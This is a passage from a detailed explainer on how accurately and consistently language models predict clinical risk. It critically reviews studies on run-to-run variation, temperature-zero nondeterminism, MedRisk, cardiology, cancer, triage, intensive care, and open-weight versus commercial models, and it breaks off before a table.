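Li and Li (2026) found the same contrast in predictions for real patients. They enrolled 128 people with knee osteoarthritis, and 111 completed six months of follow-up. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a rheumatologist read the same interview records and imaging reports, assessed each patient's current condition, and predicted the patient's WOMAC score and Kellgren-Lawrence grade six months ahead. WOMAC is a questionnaire score for pain, stiffness and difficulty with daily activities, and the Kellgren-Lawrence grade rates the damage visible on an X-ray. Another senior physician determined the actual outcomes.

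The researchers ran the model three times. The intraclass correlations between runs were 0.982 and 0.965, close to the maximum of 1, but the runs agreed exactly for only 31.5% and 6.3% of patients. An intraclass correlation compares the variation between patients with the variation between runs, so it can be high even when most patients get a different number each time. For example, if predicted scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across patients, and each patient's prediction has a standard deviation of 3 points across runs, the correlation is 15²/(15² + 3²), or 0.96.

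Exact agreement is a strict test for a score with many possible values, since 41 and 42 count as a disagreement. The typical change in points would be more informative than either figure.

The predictions weren't very accurate either:

| Prediction for six months ahead | Average WOMAC error | Kellgren-Lawrence grade exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, three runs | 5.92 to 6.58 points | 66.7% to 68.5% |
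| Rheumatologist | 3.86 points | 86.5% |
| Assuming no change | 5.43 points | |

The gap of at least 18 points between the model and the rheumatologist on the grade is too large to be plausibly due to sampling error, even with only 111 patients. The difference in WOMAC error between the model and the no-change forecast is much smaller and could be due to chance. So the study shows no benefit from using the model's forecast, but it isn't strong evidence that the forecast is worse than assuming no change. The model had agreed with the physician on 94.6% of the initial diagnoses, so assessing a patient's current condition well doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

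Advice about treatment can also change between runs. In a 2025 study they summarised for Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Landon, Savage and colleagues asked six models about four difficult decisions in hospital care, five times each. The models often changed their recommendations even when the prompt was identical. Four scenarios are too few to estimate how common this is, but the researchers chose decisions without a single correct answer, where a second run is most likely to differ.

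Agreement between repeated runs also depends on how it is measured. In *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, Buskila (2026) asked five small models 100 consumer health questions, 50 from each of two collections, and repeated each question ten times at a temperature of 0.2. Between 76% and 99% of each model's replies had unique wording. But a measure of similarity in meaning scored between 0.94 and 0.97, where 1 is identical, so most of the differences were probably paraphrases. That is reassuring for general health advice. For risk prediction, a tester should extract the numbers and compare those, because a measure of similarity in meaning could miss the difference between "her risk is about 6%" and "her risk is about 16%", which are nearly the same sentence.

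### When irrelevant details change the risk

Repeating an identical prompt is a mild test, because two doctors would rarely describe a patient in the same way. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (April 2026), Panda, Bose and Joshi examined how much irrelevant details change a model's estimate of a patient's risk of needing hospital admission. They invented 50 psychiatric patients with 15 relevant features each, such as a diagnosis and a depression score. They then added up to 50 irrelevant details in batches of five, including eye colour, favourite season and whether the patient liked chocolate.

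This gave 11 versions of each patient. The researchers ran each version five times with every combination of four prompts and four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini), for a total of 44,000 simulations. One prompt was neutral, one asked for causal logic, one emphasised the human consequences, and one cast the model as a clinical expert. For each patient, the researchers measured the absolute difference between the average of five scores and the average for the version without added details.

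The first five irrelevant details caused the largest shift in every model, and later batches added less. Scores were generally least stable with the logical prompt, which told the models to make the features' contributions add up exactly, and most stable with the clinical prompt. Some explanations gave weight to trivial facts, such as −0.5 for being bilingual in one and +0.5 for having a driving licence in another. Panda and colleagues caution that such explanations may not reflect what changed the score.

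Although the abstract reports a significant effect across all models and prompts, the shift grew significantly as details accumulated in only 10 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt, or in eight after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. The growth was significant for GPT-4o mini with all four prompts but for Gemini with only one, and that result was no longer significant after the correction.

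Part of the first jump may also be ordinary run-to-run variance. Two averages of five runs will differ even if the prompt is identical, and ignoring the direction turns every difference into a positive shift. If single scores had a spread of 5 points, two such averages would differ by about 2.5 points on average with no added details. A tester can measure this by comparing two separate batches of runs on the original description. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test of this kind. Constant run-to-run variance can't explain a shift that keeps growing as details accumulate, so the results for GPT-4o mini are better evidence of a real effect.

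A few of the added details, such as exercise and relationship status, may be relevant to mental health. The patients were also fictional and had no outcomes, so the audit measures how stable the predictions are but can't show whether the extra details made them less accurate.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers

At a temperature of 0, the same prompt should always produce the same reply, but the calculations behind each token can vary slightly. This is because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, if a computer keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101.

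Several ordinary things can change the order in which the computer adds numbers. A commercial service usually processes several users' prompts together in a batch, and the batch size can affect how the computer splits up the sums. Different graphics processors and software versions also organise the work differently. The effect is tiny, but it can reverse the ranking of two tokens that are almost equally likely. Everything the model writes afterwards depends on the new token, and long reasoning contains many such near-ties.

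*Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* (D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of hardware and software on models' answers to 91 questions about children's hormonal disorders. Four small medical models ran at a temperature of 0 on two computers with different graphics processors and different versions of CUDA, the software that controls the processor. Depending on the model, the two computers gave the same answer to between 45% and 75% of the questions. Accuracy differed between the computers by no more than 4.4 points, and no difference was significant by McNemar's test.

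The hardware and software changed together, so either could have caused the mismatches. Some may also come from the three reviewers who read the replies to decide which option each model had chosen. But D'Amario and colleagues saw different replies even from the same model on the same computer when they used two functions of one software library. Those replies began identically and diverged later.

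Commercial services add another cause of variation, since a company can update a model without changing its name. Buskila notes that these services may change without notice, and that fixing the seed (the number that starts the random choices) doesn't guarantee the same answers. A hospital that tests a model in March may be using a different one in June. If it uses an open-weight model, it can keep the same file, although a new computer may still change some answers.

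*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* defines repeatability as consistency under identical conditions and reproducibility as consistency when the conditions change. Ten runs on one computer in one afternoon measure only repeatability.

### Consistent answers can be wrong

A model that always gives the same answer may be making the same mistake each time. In D'Amario and colleagues' study, the most accurate model, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, gave the same answer in all ten runs to 25 of the 91 questions at a temperature of 0.3, and 11 of those answers were wrong. Diabetica-7B gave the same answer every time to 29 questions, and 16 of those answers were wrong. The statistical framework also found no correlation between diagnostic accuracy and either repeatability or reproducibility.

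Consistency across runs can help identify correct answers when the model is reasonably good. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B averaged 70.1% on MedQA at a temperature of 0.7. It answered 60% of the questions consistently and got 79% of those right. A hospital could use only the consistent answers and send the other cases to a doctor. But BioMistral-7B at a temperature of 0.3 was right on only 34% of the questions it answered consistently, slightly below its overall average of 37.1%. The usefulness of consistency therefore depends on the model, and a tester has to check it against known answers.

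Larger models seem to answer more consistently. At a temperature of 0.3, three models with 50–80 billion parameters answered 96–99% of the general-knowledge questions consistently, compared with 53–79% for three small general models. Pinhanez and colleagues warn that large models are more likely to have been trained on the questions, which could make their answers more consistent than they would be on new questions.

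### Planning and reporting a test

1. Choose the number of cases from the margin you need. For a margin of ±*m*, the formula is *n* = *p*(1 − *p*)(1.96/*m*)². With an accuracy near 50%, ±5 points takes 385 cases and ±3 points takes 1,068. For sensitivity, count only the patients with the outcome. A hundred deaths give a margin of about ±9 points for a sensitivity of 70%, so if 5% of patients die, the test needs about 2,000 patients.

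2. A comparison of two models needs its own calculation. If they differ in whether they are right on a share *q* of the cases, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* is about 7.84*q*/*d*². With *q* at 20%, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 630 cases, and detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,740.

3. Spend the budget on new cases before repeats. For estimating accuracy, 5,000 patients once each are better than 1,000 patients five times each. If there are only a few hundred suitable patients, repeating all of them is the only way left to reduce the error.

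4. Run at least a subset of cases ten times to measure stability. A spread estimated from five runs could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the reported figure, and with ten runs the range narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times. The share of patients whose answer changes needs fewer runs, because every patient contributes to it. Two or three runs on 200 patients already give a useful estimate.

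5. Repeat part of the test on another day, and on another computer if the model runs locally. Use the temperature and prompt that doctors would use.

6. Calculate the margin by resampling whole patients, as Buskila did with whole questions. The tester draws a new set of the same size at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the answers for each patient drawn, and recalculates the score. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the scores gives the interval. The method also works for AUROC and the Brier score, for which there is no formula as simple as the one for accuracy.

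7. Report the number of cases and outcomes, the number of runs, the exact model version and test dates, the temperature, the accuracy with its margin, and the spread between runs as a separate figure. For a comparison, add the number of cases that only one model got right. Publish the answers to individual cases if privacy rules allow it.

8. For predicted risks, also report how often repeated runs put a patient on different sides of the threshold for action. If doctors would send the woman with pneumonia to hospital at a risk of 10%, a change from 2% to 5% makes no difference to her care, but a change from 8% to 12% does.

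## Accuracy by specialty and condition

An overall accuracy score averages results across all patients, so it may not show a heart clinic how well a model predicts risk for heart patients. A separate score for each specialty is more relevant, but it has a larger margin of error because it is based on fewer cases.

### MedRisk's four subgroups

Liu and colleagues published separate MedRisk scores for the test's most common disease, symptom, specialty and organ system. These are stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief blockage with stroke-like symptoms), shortness of breath, internal medicine and the heart. The percentages are consistent with groups of 142, 316, 857 and 259 questions, respectively, in each half of the test. These total more than the 1,232 questions in a half, so the groups overlap. For example, a question about a heart patient with shortness of breath could count in three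 groups.

Each cell gives the accuracy on the qualitative half, then on the quantitative half. The margins are for a score near 50%.

| Group | 95% margin | o1 | GPT-4.5 | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke/TIA | ±8.2 | 61.3 / 60.6 | 57.0 / 39.4 | 52.8 / 32.4 |
| Shortness of breath | ±5.5 | 56.3 / 58.2 | 55.4 / 37.7 | 48.4 / 32.0 |
| Internal medicine | ±3.3 | 56.6 / 58.5 | 53.8 / 39.8 | 48.3 / 35.6 |
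| Cardiac | ±6.1 | 55.6 / 61.0 | 57.5 / 42.5 | 53.3 / 38.2 |

For these three models, no difference in accuracy between specialty groups is larger than its margin of error. For example, o1 scored 5.7 points higher on qualitative questions about stroke than on cardiac ones, but the margin for that gap is about ±10 points. Some differences between models and between types of question do exceed their margins. On quantitative questions, o1 beat GPT-4.5 by at least 18 points in every group. The form of the answer affected GPT-4.5's accuracy far more than the specialty did, and it scored 14 to 18 points lower on quantitative questions than on qualitative ones in every group.

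Some weaker models did show a gap between groups. Mistral-7B got 47.9% of the qualitative stroke questions right but only 29.7% of those on shortness of breath, a difference of 18.2 points with a margin of about ±10. In the qualitative half, all ten models without tools did better on stroke than on internal medicine, but they all answered the same 142 stroke questions, so a batch that happened to be easy would have helped all ten. In the quantitative half, seven of the ten did worse on stroke than on internal medicine. The scores therefore don't show that stroke risk is easier to predict in general.

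### Rare diseases and cancers in MedRisk

Liu and colleagues also compared models on five rare diseases and six cancers. They report that RiskAgent, their system that uses calculators, beat o1 by 27.27 points and GPT-4.5 by 45.46 points on idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a rare disease that scars the lungs. Those leads are consistent with differences of 3 and 5 questions out of 11. RiskAgent also led by at least 37.5 points on gastric cancer, consistent with 3 questions out of 8, and by at least 28.57 points on breast cancer, consistent with 2 out of 7.

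Larger groups with the same proportions, such as 6 out of 22, would also fit, but the groups are probably small because the whole test set has about 16 questions per disease, or eight in each half.

RiskAgent's leads over o1 on lung fibrosis and breast cancer could be luck. The lung fibrosis lead of 3 out of 11 is most convincing if RiskAgent correctly answered three questions that o1 got wrong, and o1 never did the reverse. Even then, if the two systems were equally good, all three disagreements would favour the same system a quarter of the time, as often as three coin tosses all match. For the two breast cancer questions, the chance is one half. Liu and colleagues also picked these leads from 11 diseases, which makes luck more likely.

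RiskAgent's lead of about 20 points on the whole test is well established, so it may well be better on lung fibrosis too, but 11 questions are too few to measure by how much. The test has about six questions per calculator, so these 11 may cover only two calculators, and the result would then depend mostly on whether a model got two formulas right.

### Heart disease

Cardiology has well-known risk scores and many patients, so researchers have tested models on it in several ways. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, the study in which models extracted the facts well but struggled to compute SCORE2, also tested eight clinicians. GPT-4o, the best of the 11 models, agreed with the committee of three cardiologists more closely (weighted kappa 0.69) than the clinicians did (pooled weighted kappa 0.52).

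The 95% intervals overlap (0.28 to 0.67 for the clinicians and 0.44 to 0.84 for GPT-4o), so this is weak evidence that GPT-4o does better than clinicians. The comparison also favours the models, because it compares the highest of 11 uncertain scores with an average. Letting software do the calculation raised every model's agreement, and a doctor who typed the same facts into a SCORE2 calculator might improve just as much.

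Ten of the 11 models underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it. Underestimation is probably the worse error in prevention, because a patient placed in too low a risk category may miss out on treatment.

*CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) uses real records from a Shanghai hospital to test models on 13 cardiology tasks. In one task, with 149 cases, the models had to work out a named risk score, such as GRACE (death after a heart attack or similar emergency), CHA2DS2-VASc (stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat) or HAS-BLED (serious bleeding on blood thinners). Each description contains irrelevant details as well as the facts needed for the score, and the models had no calculator.

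The seven models, all from 2026, averaged 68.79 out of 100, and the best scored 17.21 points higher than the worst. This score combines the share of required points that an answer contained with a judgement of its overall quality, and gives more weight to the share of required points. It is not the percentage of risk scores the models got right. The quality marks averaged 24.70 points higher than the marks for required points. If the combined score is a weighted average, the answers contained an average of between 56% and 69% of the required points. A reader who saw only the combined score, or only a fluent answer, could easily miss these omissions.

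Li and colleagues give no margins of error. With 149 cases, the gap between the best and worst models is probably real, but models a few points apart could easily rank differently in another sample. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did best on risk scores, although GPT-5.4 had the highest average over all 13 tasks. The same seven models averaged 86.38 when compiling test reports and 17.25 when reading electrocardiograms. Accuracy in cardiology therefore depends on the task, and the risk-scoring results are the most relevant to a clinic that wants risk scores.

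*Large Language Models and Artificial Neural Networks for Assessing 1-Year Mortality* (2025) tested predictions against actual deaths, whereas CardioBench's risk-scoring task and the SCORE2 study measure agreement with a rule or with experts. It covered 2,758 patients from MIMIC-IV who had left hospital alive after a first admission for a heart attack, 475 of whom died within a year. Two small open-weight models, Qwen-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, were given each patient's discharge record and estimated the risk from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The study compared them with SWEDEHEART-AI, a neural network that uses 21 facts about each patient and that other researchers had trained on Swedish patients.

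| Predictor | C-index | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWEDEHEART-AI | 0.72 | 68.8% | 63.6% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 0.65 | 70.6% | 48.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.56 | 81.2% | 11.4% |

The C-index is a version of AUROC that accounts for when patients died. Ranking the models by accuracy exactly reverses their order. Llama-3 has the highest accuracy because it predicted survival for nearly everyone, but it missed almost nine in ten deaths. Predicting survival for every patient would have been 82.8% accurate.

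SWEDEHEART-AI predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred, perhaps because the American patients differed from the Swedish ones. If doctors acted at a predicted risk of 15%, its net benefit would still be higher than Qwen-2's, by about 13 correct flags per 1,000 patients. Both language models date from 2024 and are small enough to run on a laptop, so the study doesn't show how a leading model would do.

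### Cancer

*TrajOnco* (Zeng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 cancers using one method. TrajOnco splits a patient's record into time periods and gives each to a copy of GPT-4.1-mini, which updates a running summary and passes it on. A final copy then rates, from 1 to 10, the patient's risk of being diagnosed with a particular cancer a year later. The system was not trained on the task, and only the name of the cancer changes in the prompt.

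For each cancer, the researchers picked 500 patients who had it and 500 who didn't, matched by sex and ten-year age group. AUROC ranged from 0.64 for colorectal cancer to 0.80 for liver cancer, according to *ASCO 2026* (Zeng, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a summary on the website of Truveta, the American health-data company that built TrajOnco. The next highest were lung cancer at 0.79, leukaemia at 0.75 and prostate cancer at 0.74. The margin for each figure is about ±0.03, so liver cancer was clearly easier to predict than colorectal cancer, but the order of the cancers in between is uncertain.

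TrajOnco scored 0.785 on lung cancer, and boosted trees scored 0.796. That is a good result for TrajOnco, which had no training on the task, while the trees were trained on most of a separate set of 337,000 patients. But Truveta supplied the system, the records and the computing resources, and five of the paper's seven authors list it as an affiliation. A test by an outside team on another company's records would be more convincing.

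Matching by age makes the task harder, because old age is one of the strongest signs of cancer risk and the model can't use it to tell matched patients apart. When Zeng and colleagues tested lung cancer prediction without matching, with 250 controls for each case, AUROC rose from 0.785 to 0.871.

Precision, by contrast, looks much better in a matched test than in a group where few patients will get the disease. Suppose a cut-off catches 70% of the patients who will get lung cancer and wrongly flags 25% of the others. In a matched test with 500 patients who will get cancer and 500 who won't, the model flags 350 correctly and 125 wrongly, so its precision is 74%. With 250 controls per case, a test with 100 cases has 25,000 controls. The model then flags 70 patients correctly and 6,250 wrongly, so its precision is about 1%. A doctor who relied on the matched-test figure would greatly overestimate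 a flagged patient's risk of cancer.

Longer records may also have raised the predicted risk, even when nothing in them pointed to cancer. Patients with cancer typically had four to five and a half years of history on file, compared with two to three years for the controls. Zeng and colleagues checked a related possibility for lung cancer by grouping patients by how often they had visited a doctor, and AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.80 in every group. They report no such check for the other 14 cancers.

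### Emergency departments

Most emergency medicine studies test how well models assign triage levels, which measure how urgently patients need care now. This urgency is closely related to the risk of getting worse. The usual scale is the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests, with seven models and 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki. The models received each patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs. They had to give an ESI level, choose a clinic and predict whether the patient would be admitted. The reference answers were the decisions of the hospital's doctors.

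Claude Sonnet 4 predicted admission best, with a kappa of about 0.46. It correctly classified about 75% of the patients whom the doctors admitted and about 76% of those they sent home. The fast version of GPT-5 identified fewer than 25% of the admitted patients. DeepSeek had the best weighted kappa for the ESI level, at 0.467. The paper's abstract reports the same figure for Claude, but the detailed results list 0.402.

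The large number of patients makes sampling error tiny, but it doesn't reduce other errors. The researchers excluded invalid answers, such as the name of a clinic that doesn't exist. This removed 2.1% of the patients for one version of GPT-5 and 9.6% for DeepSeek, which may have made DeepSeek look more accurate than it is.

This study also has F1 scores by specialty, though for choosing the clinic rather than predicting risk. The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1. Claude scored 0.872 for ophthalmology, 0.849 for paediatrics and 0.740 for cardiology. It did much worse for the two destinations that depend on how ill the patient is, scoring 0.185 for the resuscitation room and 0.235 for the fast track for minor problems.

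Claude scored 0.018 for orthopaedics. A broken wrist isn't much harder to assign to a specialty than an eye injury, so a score this close to zero probably reflects a mismatch between the hospital's categories and Claude's. For example, the hospital may send simple fractures to its fast track, while Claude sends them to orthopaedics. An odd result for one specialty is a reason to read some of the answers before concluding that the model is weak in that field.

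Models do much worse when the facts emerge gradually. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked six models for the ESI level at five points in conversations between a nurse and a patient. Three clinicians reached weighted kappas between 0.887 and 0.929, while the best model reached 0.295. The models picked up relevant facts from later in the conversation, but on average they assigned the correct level a lower probability as it went on.

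Language models wrote 425 of the 475 conversations, and clinicians wrote the other 50. The cases may therefore be clearer than real ones, which would raise the clinicians' agreement. But clearer cases don't explain why the models did so badly on the same conversations. A model that does well on a finished record may therefore be much less useful at triage, before anyone has written the record.

### Intensive care and surgery

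Death is common in intensive care and easy to verify, but the patients are all very ill, so a model can struggle to distinguish those who will die from those who will survive. In *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o first-day notes from MIMIC-III for intensive-care patients with acute kidney failure. In a test group where half the patients had died, GPT-4o predicted 53% of outcomes correctly. It identified 93% of the patients who died but only 13% of those who survived.

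Despite its high sensitivity, GPT-4o would be of little use for early warning. Of the original 4,714 patients, 19.3% died. At those error rates, GPT-4o would have flagged about 4,150 patients, of whom about 850 died. Its precision would have been about 20%, barely better than flagging patients at random.

The wording of the prompt may explain much of this. The researchers told the model to answer "Yes" if the note suggested a risk of death in hospital, but they counted "Yes" as a prediction that the patient would die. Nearly every patient with kidney failure in intensive care is at some risk. If the researchers had asked for a percentage, they could have chosen a sensible cut-off. Zhu and colleagues asked for probabilities from first-day notes in the same database, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked patients very well, although their study was not limited to patients with kidney failure.

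GPT-4 ranked cardiac arrest patients fairly well by their risk of dying in hospital. The review *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine* reports that Amacher and colleagues gave the model 16 facts taken from established scores, and its predictions had an AUROC of 0.85. A second review, *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine*, reports an AUROC of 0.83 for the established scores, so GPT-4 had little or no advantage over them.

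The first review also describes one of the few comparisons of a model with doctors on a real outcome. Liu and colleagues (not the MedRisk team) followed patients at several hospitals who were receiving high-flow oxygen through the nose, and compared predictions of who would need a breathing tube within 48 hours. GPT-4 had an AUROC of 0.82, about the same as specialists, while doctors from other fields scored 0.66. If that result holds up elsewhere, a model could be most useful where no specialist is available.

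For severe pneumonia, *Comparing the performance of radiomics, nomograms, machine learning, and large language models* reports AUROCs of up to 0.78 with ChatGPT and 0.75 with Gemini and Claude for predicting death within 28 days. The test group had only about 120 patients, so that difference means little. The scores come from a neural network that took each language model's estimate as an input and was trained on other patients from the same group, so they don't show how well ChatGPT would do alone.

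In surgery, Chung and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict outcomes from notes written before the operation. Its F1 score was 0.86 for death in hospital and 0.61 for unplanned admission. According to the second review, 0.86 was 76% better than random guessing, which means guessing would score about 0.49. Guessing would normally score that high only if about half the patients had died, so the test group was probably very different from a typical group of surgical patients. GPT-4's estimates of days in intensive care were off by 1.1 days on average, the same as a baseline that ignored the patients' details.

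*Perioperative Risk Stratification with AI-Powered Chatbots*, another review, describes a much larger surgical study in which Alba and colleagues (2025) predicted six complications in 84,875 operations. They used older, smaller language models trained on medical text. AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 across complications, and overall performance was similar to the standard American surgical risk calculator's. But the models' sensitivity was 8.4 points lower on average, and the gap was largest for rare complications.

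### What makes one condition harder than another

The best evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who tested MedJev, the small open-weight model that returns probabilities without writing text, on several outcomes at the same hospital. They also trained two conventional predictors for each outcome on up to 1,000 patients. The table shows the better of the two, and its last column was calculated from unrounded scores.

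| Outcome | MedJev AUROC | Trained predictor AUROC | Trained predictor's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.926 | 0.902 | −0.023 (−0.054 to 0.006) |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.671 | 0.684 | 0.012 (−0.028 to 0.053) |
| Stay longer than 7 days | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.045 (0.011 to 0.080) |
| Admission, predicted at triage | 0.745 | 0.809 | 0.064 (0.034 to 0.093) |
| Admission, predicted 2 hours after arrival | 0.742 | 0.824 | 0.081 (0.053 to 0.113) |

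MedJev's AUROC is lowest for readmission, but the trained predictor hardly did better, so the records may contain little information that helps predict it. Staff often don't write down social causes, such as having nobody at home to help. For admission, the trained predictor did clearly better with the same information, so the records contained useful information that MedJev weighed poorly, probably because the decision to admit depends on local habits and free beds as well as on illness.

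Death, whose danger signs medical texts describe well, was the easiest outcome for MedJev to predict and the one where training helped least. Only 2.6% of the patients died, so 1,000 training patients included only about 26 deaths to learn from. A rare outcome therefore gives a zero-shot model a relative advantage over a conventional predictor trained on few patients. It also makes the model's accuracy harder to measure, because the test data contain few deaths too.

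When a calculator supplies the reference answer, models seem to do better if the score is well known. CHA2DS2-VASc appears often in textbooks and on websites, and calculating it only requires adding small whole numbers. SCORE2 requires an equation with many coefficients, and the score for a rare lung disease appears in far fewer texts. This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by comparing accuracy with how often each score appears in training text.

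Accuracy depends heavily on how much relevant information the record contains. When Zeng and colleagues cut TrajOnco's input to the most recent half-year or so, its AUROC for lung cancer was 0.614, compared with 0.789 when it had an average of 5.7 years of records. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-5, a much stronger model, had little effect. In the kidney-failure study, the notes of patients whose deaths GPT-4o missed were about a third as long as those of patients whose deaths it caught. But the survivors it wrongly flagged had notes about twice as long as those of the survivors it classified correctly, often full of alarming terms and treatments.

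The effect of timing also differs between diseases. TrajOnco scored much better on colorectal cancer six months before diagnosis than a year before, while its scores for liver and lung cancer had already levelled off at a year. Colorectal cancer may leave few traces in the record until shortly before diagnosis. A ranking of cancers by how hard they are to predict could therefore be different at six months than at a year.

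A specialty that is hard for most models may not be hard for all of them. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested ten models on Chinese-language cases from 12 hospital departments. The test scores how well an answer applies medical evidence and doesn't directly measure how well models predict outcomes. Nine models did worst in obstetrics and gynaecology, scoring between 0.124 and 0.262 out of 1. The tenth, a medical model called Baichuan-M4, scored 0.533 there and did worst in neurology. Poor results in obstetrics and gynaecology may therefore come from gaps in what most models have learned, which a later model could fill.

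### Why the figures don't make a league table

The scores for death after cardiac arrest (0.85), lung cancer (0.79) and death after a heart attack (0.65) can't be used to rank how well models predict each condition, because they come from different models and different kinds of patients. Differences between patients can change a score as much as the disease does. Removing the age matching raised TrajOnco's lung cancer score by 0.086, more than half the gap between the cancers it predicts best and worst.

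Many of the other figures use different scales. For triage alone, Nedos and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.467, Srirag and colleagues report 0.295, and *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026) reports that two small open-weight models gave the exact triage level for 53.59% of patients. Kappa and exact agreement both depend on how many patients fall into each level. If 60% of patients were at level 3, a model that always answered "3" would have 60% exact agreement and a kappa of zero.

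The highest score a model can reach also depends on the reference answer. A model could in principle agree perfectly with SCORE2, because a formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Disagreement among doctors limits how closely a model can match their judgments, and chance limits how well it can predict outcomes. A kappa of 0.69 against a committee is not comparable to an AUROC of 0.69 for deaths.

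A fairer comparison is the gap between a model and another predictor on the same patients, as in Lee and colleagues' table. This gap also depends on how well the other predictor was trained. MedJev did slightly better than its comparison predictor for death in hospital, and TrajOnco did slightly worse for lung cancer, but MedJev's comparison predictor was trained on at most 1,000 patients and TrajOnco's on hundreds of thousands. Finding out whether a model is better at cardiology than at cancer would require testing it with the same prompt and time limit on patients from the same hospital, against a similarly well-trained predictor, with enough patients with each outcome to keep the margins of error small.

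## Open-weight models compared with commercial ones

Open-weight models let a hospital keep patient records on site, but on MedRisk they scored far below the best commercial models. OpenAI had trained those commercial models to reason at length before answering, which seems to explain more of the gap than whether the weights are open.

### MedRisk's scores by model

Liu and colleagues tested six open-weight models, two of them medical, and four commercial models from OpenAI. Guessing would score 25% on either half.

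| Model | Type | Risk groups | Numerical risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Open-weight | 35.47% | 24.35% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Open-weight | 43.75% | 32.06% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Open-weight | 34.42% | 18.83% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | Open-weight | 48.62% | 34.42% |
| PMC-LLaMA-13B | Open-weight, medical | 18.83% | 15.83% |
| Meditron-70B | Open-weight, medical | 27.19% | 24.59% |
| GPT-4o | Commercial | 50.68% | 38.39% |
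| GPT-4.5 | Commercial | 54.22% | 39.04% |
| o3-mini | Commercial, reasoning | 52.55% | 55.91% |
| o1 | Commercial, reasoning | 56.25% | 58.77% |

The best open-weight model, LLaMA-3-70B, scores 2.06 points below GPT-4o on risk groups. The margin of error for that gap is ±3.9 points if the sampling errors of the two scores are treated as independent, so the two models could easily be equally good. LLaMA-3-70B scores 7.63 points below o1, a gap too large to be sampling error even with the margin of about ±7 points that would apply if a model always got either all or none of a calculator's questions right.

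On numerical risks, LLaMA-3-70B scores 3.97 points below GPT-4o, which is barely outside the ordinary margin of ±3.8 and well inside the wider one. It scores 24.35 points below o1, and a rough correction for guessing widens that gap. The correction implies that o1 answered about 45% of the questions correctly without guessing, compared with 18% for GPT-4o and 13% for LLaMA-3-70B.

Multiple-choice questions can understate the differences between models. Liu and colleagues also report scores on MedCalc-Bench, which is not multiple-choice. On its 240 risk-score cases, LLaMA-3-8B was right 11.25% of the time and GPT-4o 32.50%, a gap of 21 points. The gap between the same two models is only 6 points on the multiple-choice questions in MedRisk's numerical half, partly because lucky guesses raise a weak model's score more than a strong one's.

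The ranking of the open-weight models also depends on the test. Mixtral-8x7B scores 13 points lower than LLaMA-3-8B on the numerical half of MedRisk but 6 points higher on MedCalc-Bench as a whole (22.35% against 16.43%). Unreadable answers probably explain Mixtral's low MedRisk score.

### How much of the gap comes from reasoning

Developers train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, to write out a long series of steps before answering. GPT-4.5, a commercial model that OpenAI released after o1, is not a reasoning model. On numerical risks, it scored only 4.62 points more than the open-weight LLaMA-3-70B and 19.73 points less than o1. So about four-fifths of the gap between LLaMA-3-70B and o1 is a gap between two commercial models from the same company. Even o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI sells as small and cheap, beat GPT-4.5 by almost 17 points.

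On MedRisk, the six general models that don't reason at length all scored 11 to 16 points lower on numerical risks than on risk groups, while the two reasoning models scored slightly higher on numerical risks. To work out a numerical risk, a model usually has to recall how many points each finding carries, add them up and convert the total. A model that writes out these steps is less likely to lose track of them.

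o1 and GPT-4.5 probably also differ in ways that OpenAI hasn't published, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. MedRisk has no scores for an open-weight reasoning model, although DeepSeek had released one, DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, so the table can't show how much of the gap such a model would close.

Testoni and Calixto (2025) tested ten open-weight models on medical exam questions in *Mind the Gap*. One was DeepSeek-R1-70B, which DeepSeek made by training Llama-3.3-70B on reasoning written by the full-size R1. It averaged 85.1% across five common specialties, with 145 questions in each, while Llama-3.3-70B averaged 77.1%. The two models are the same size and both are open-weight, so the 8-point gain must come from the extra training. Another open-weight reasoning model, s1.1-32B, scored 85.0% with less than half as many parameters.

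For patients' actual outcomes, the benefit of reasoning is much less consistent. In the preprint of *ClinicRealm*, Zhu and colleagues tested a reasoning and a non-reasoning model from both DeepSeek and OpenAI. These are the AUROCs on MIMIC-IV, using the longest prompt for the measurements:

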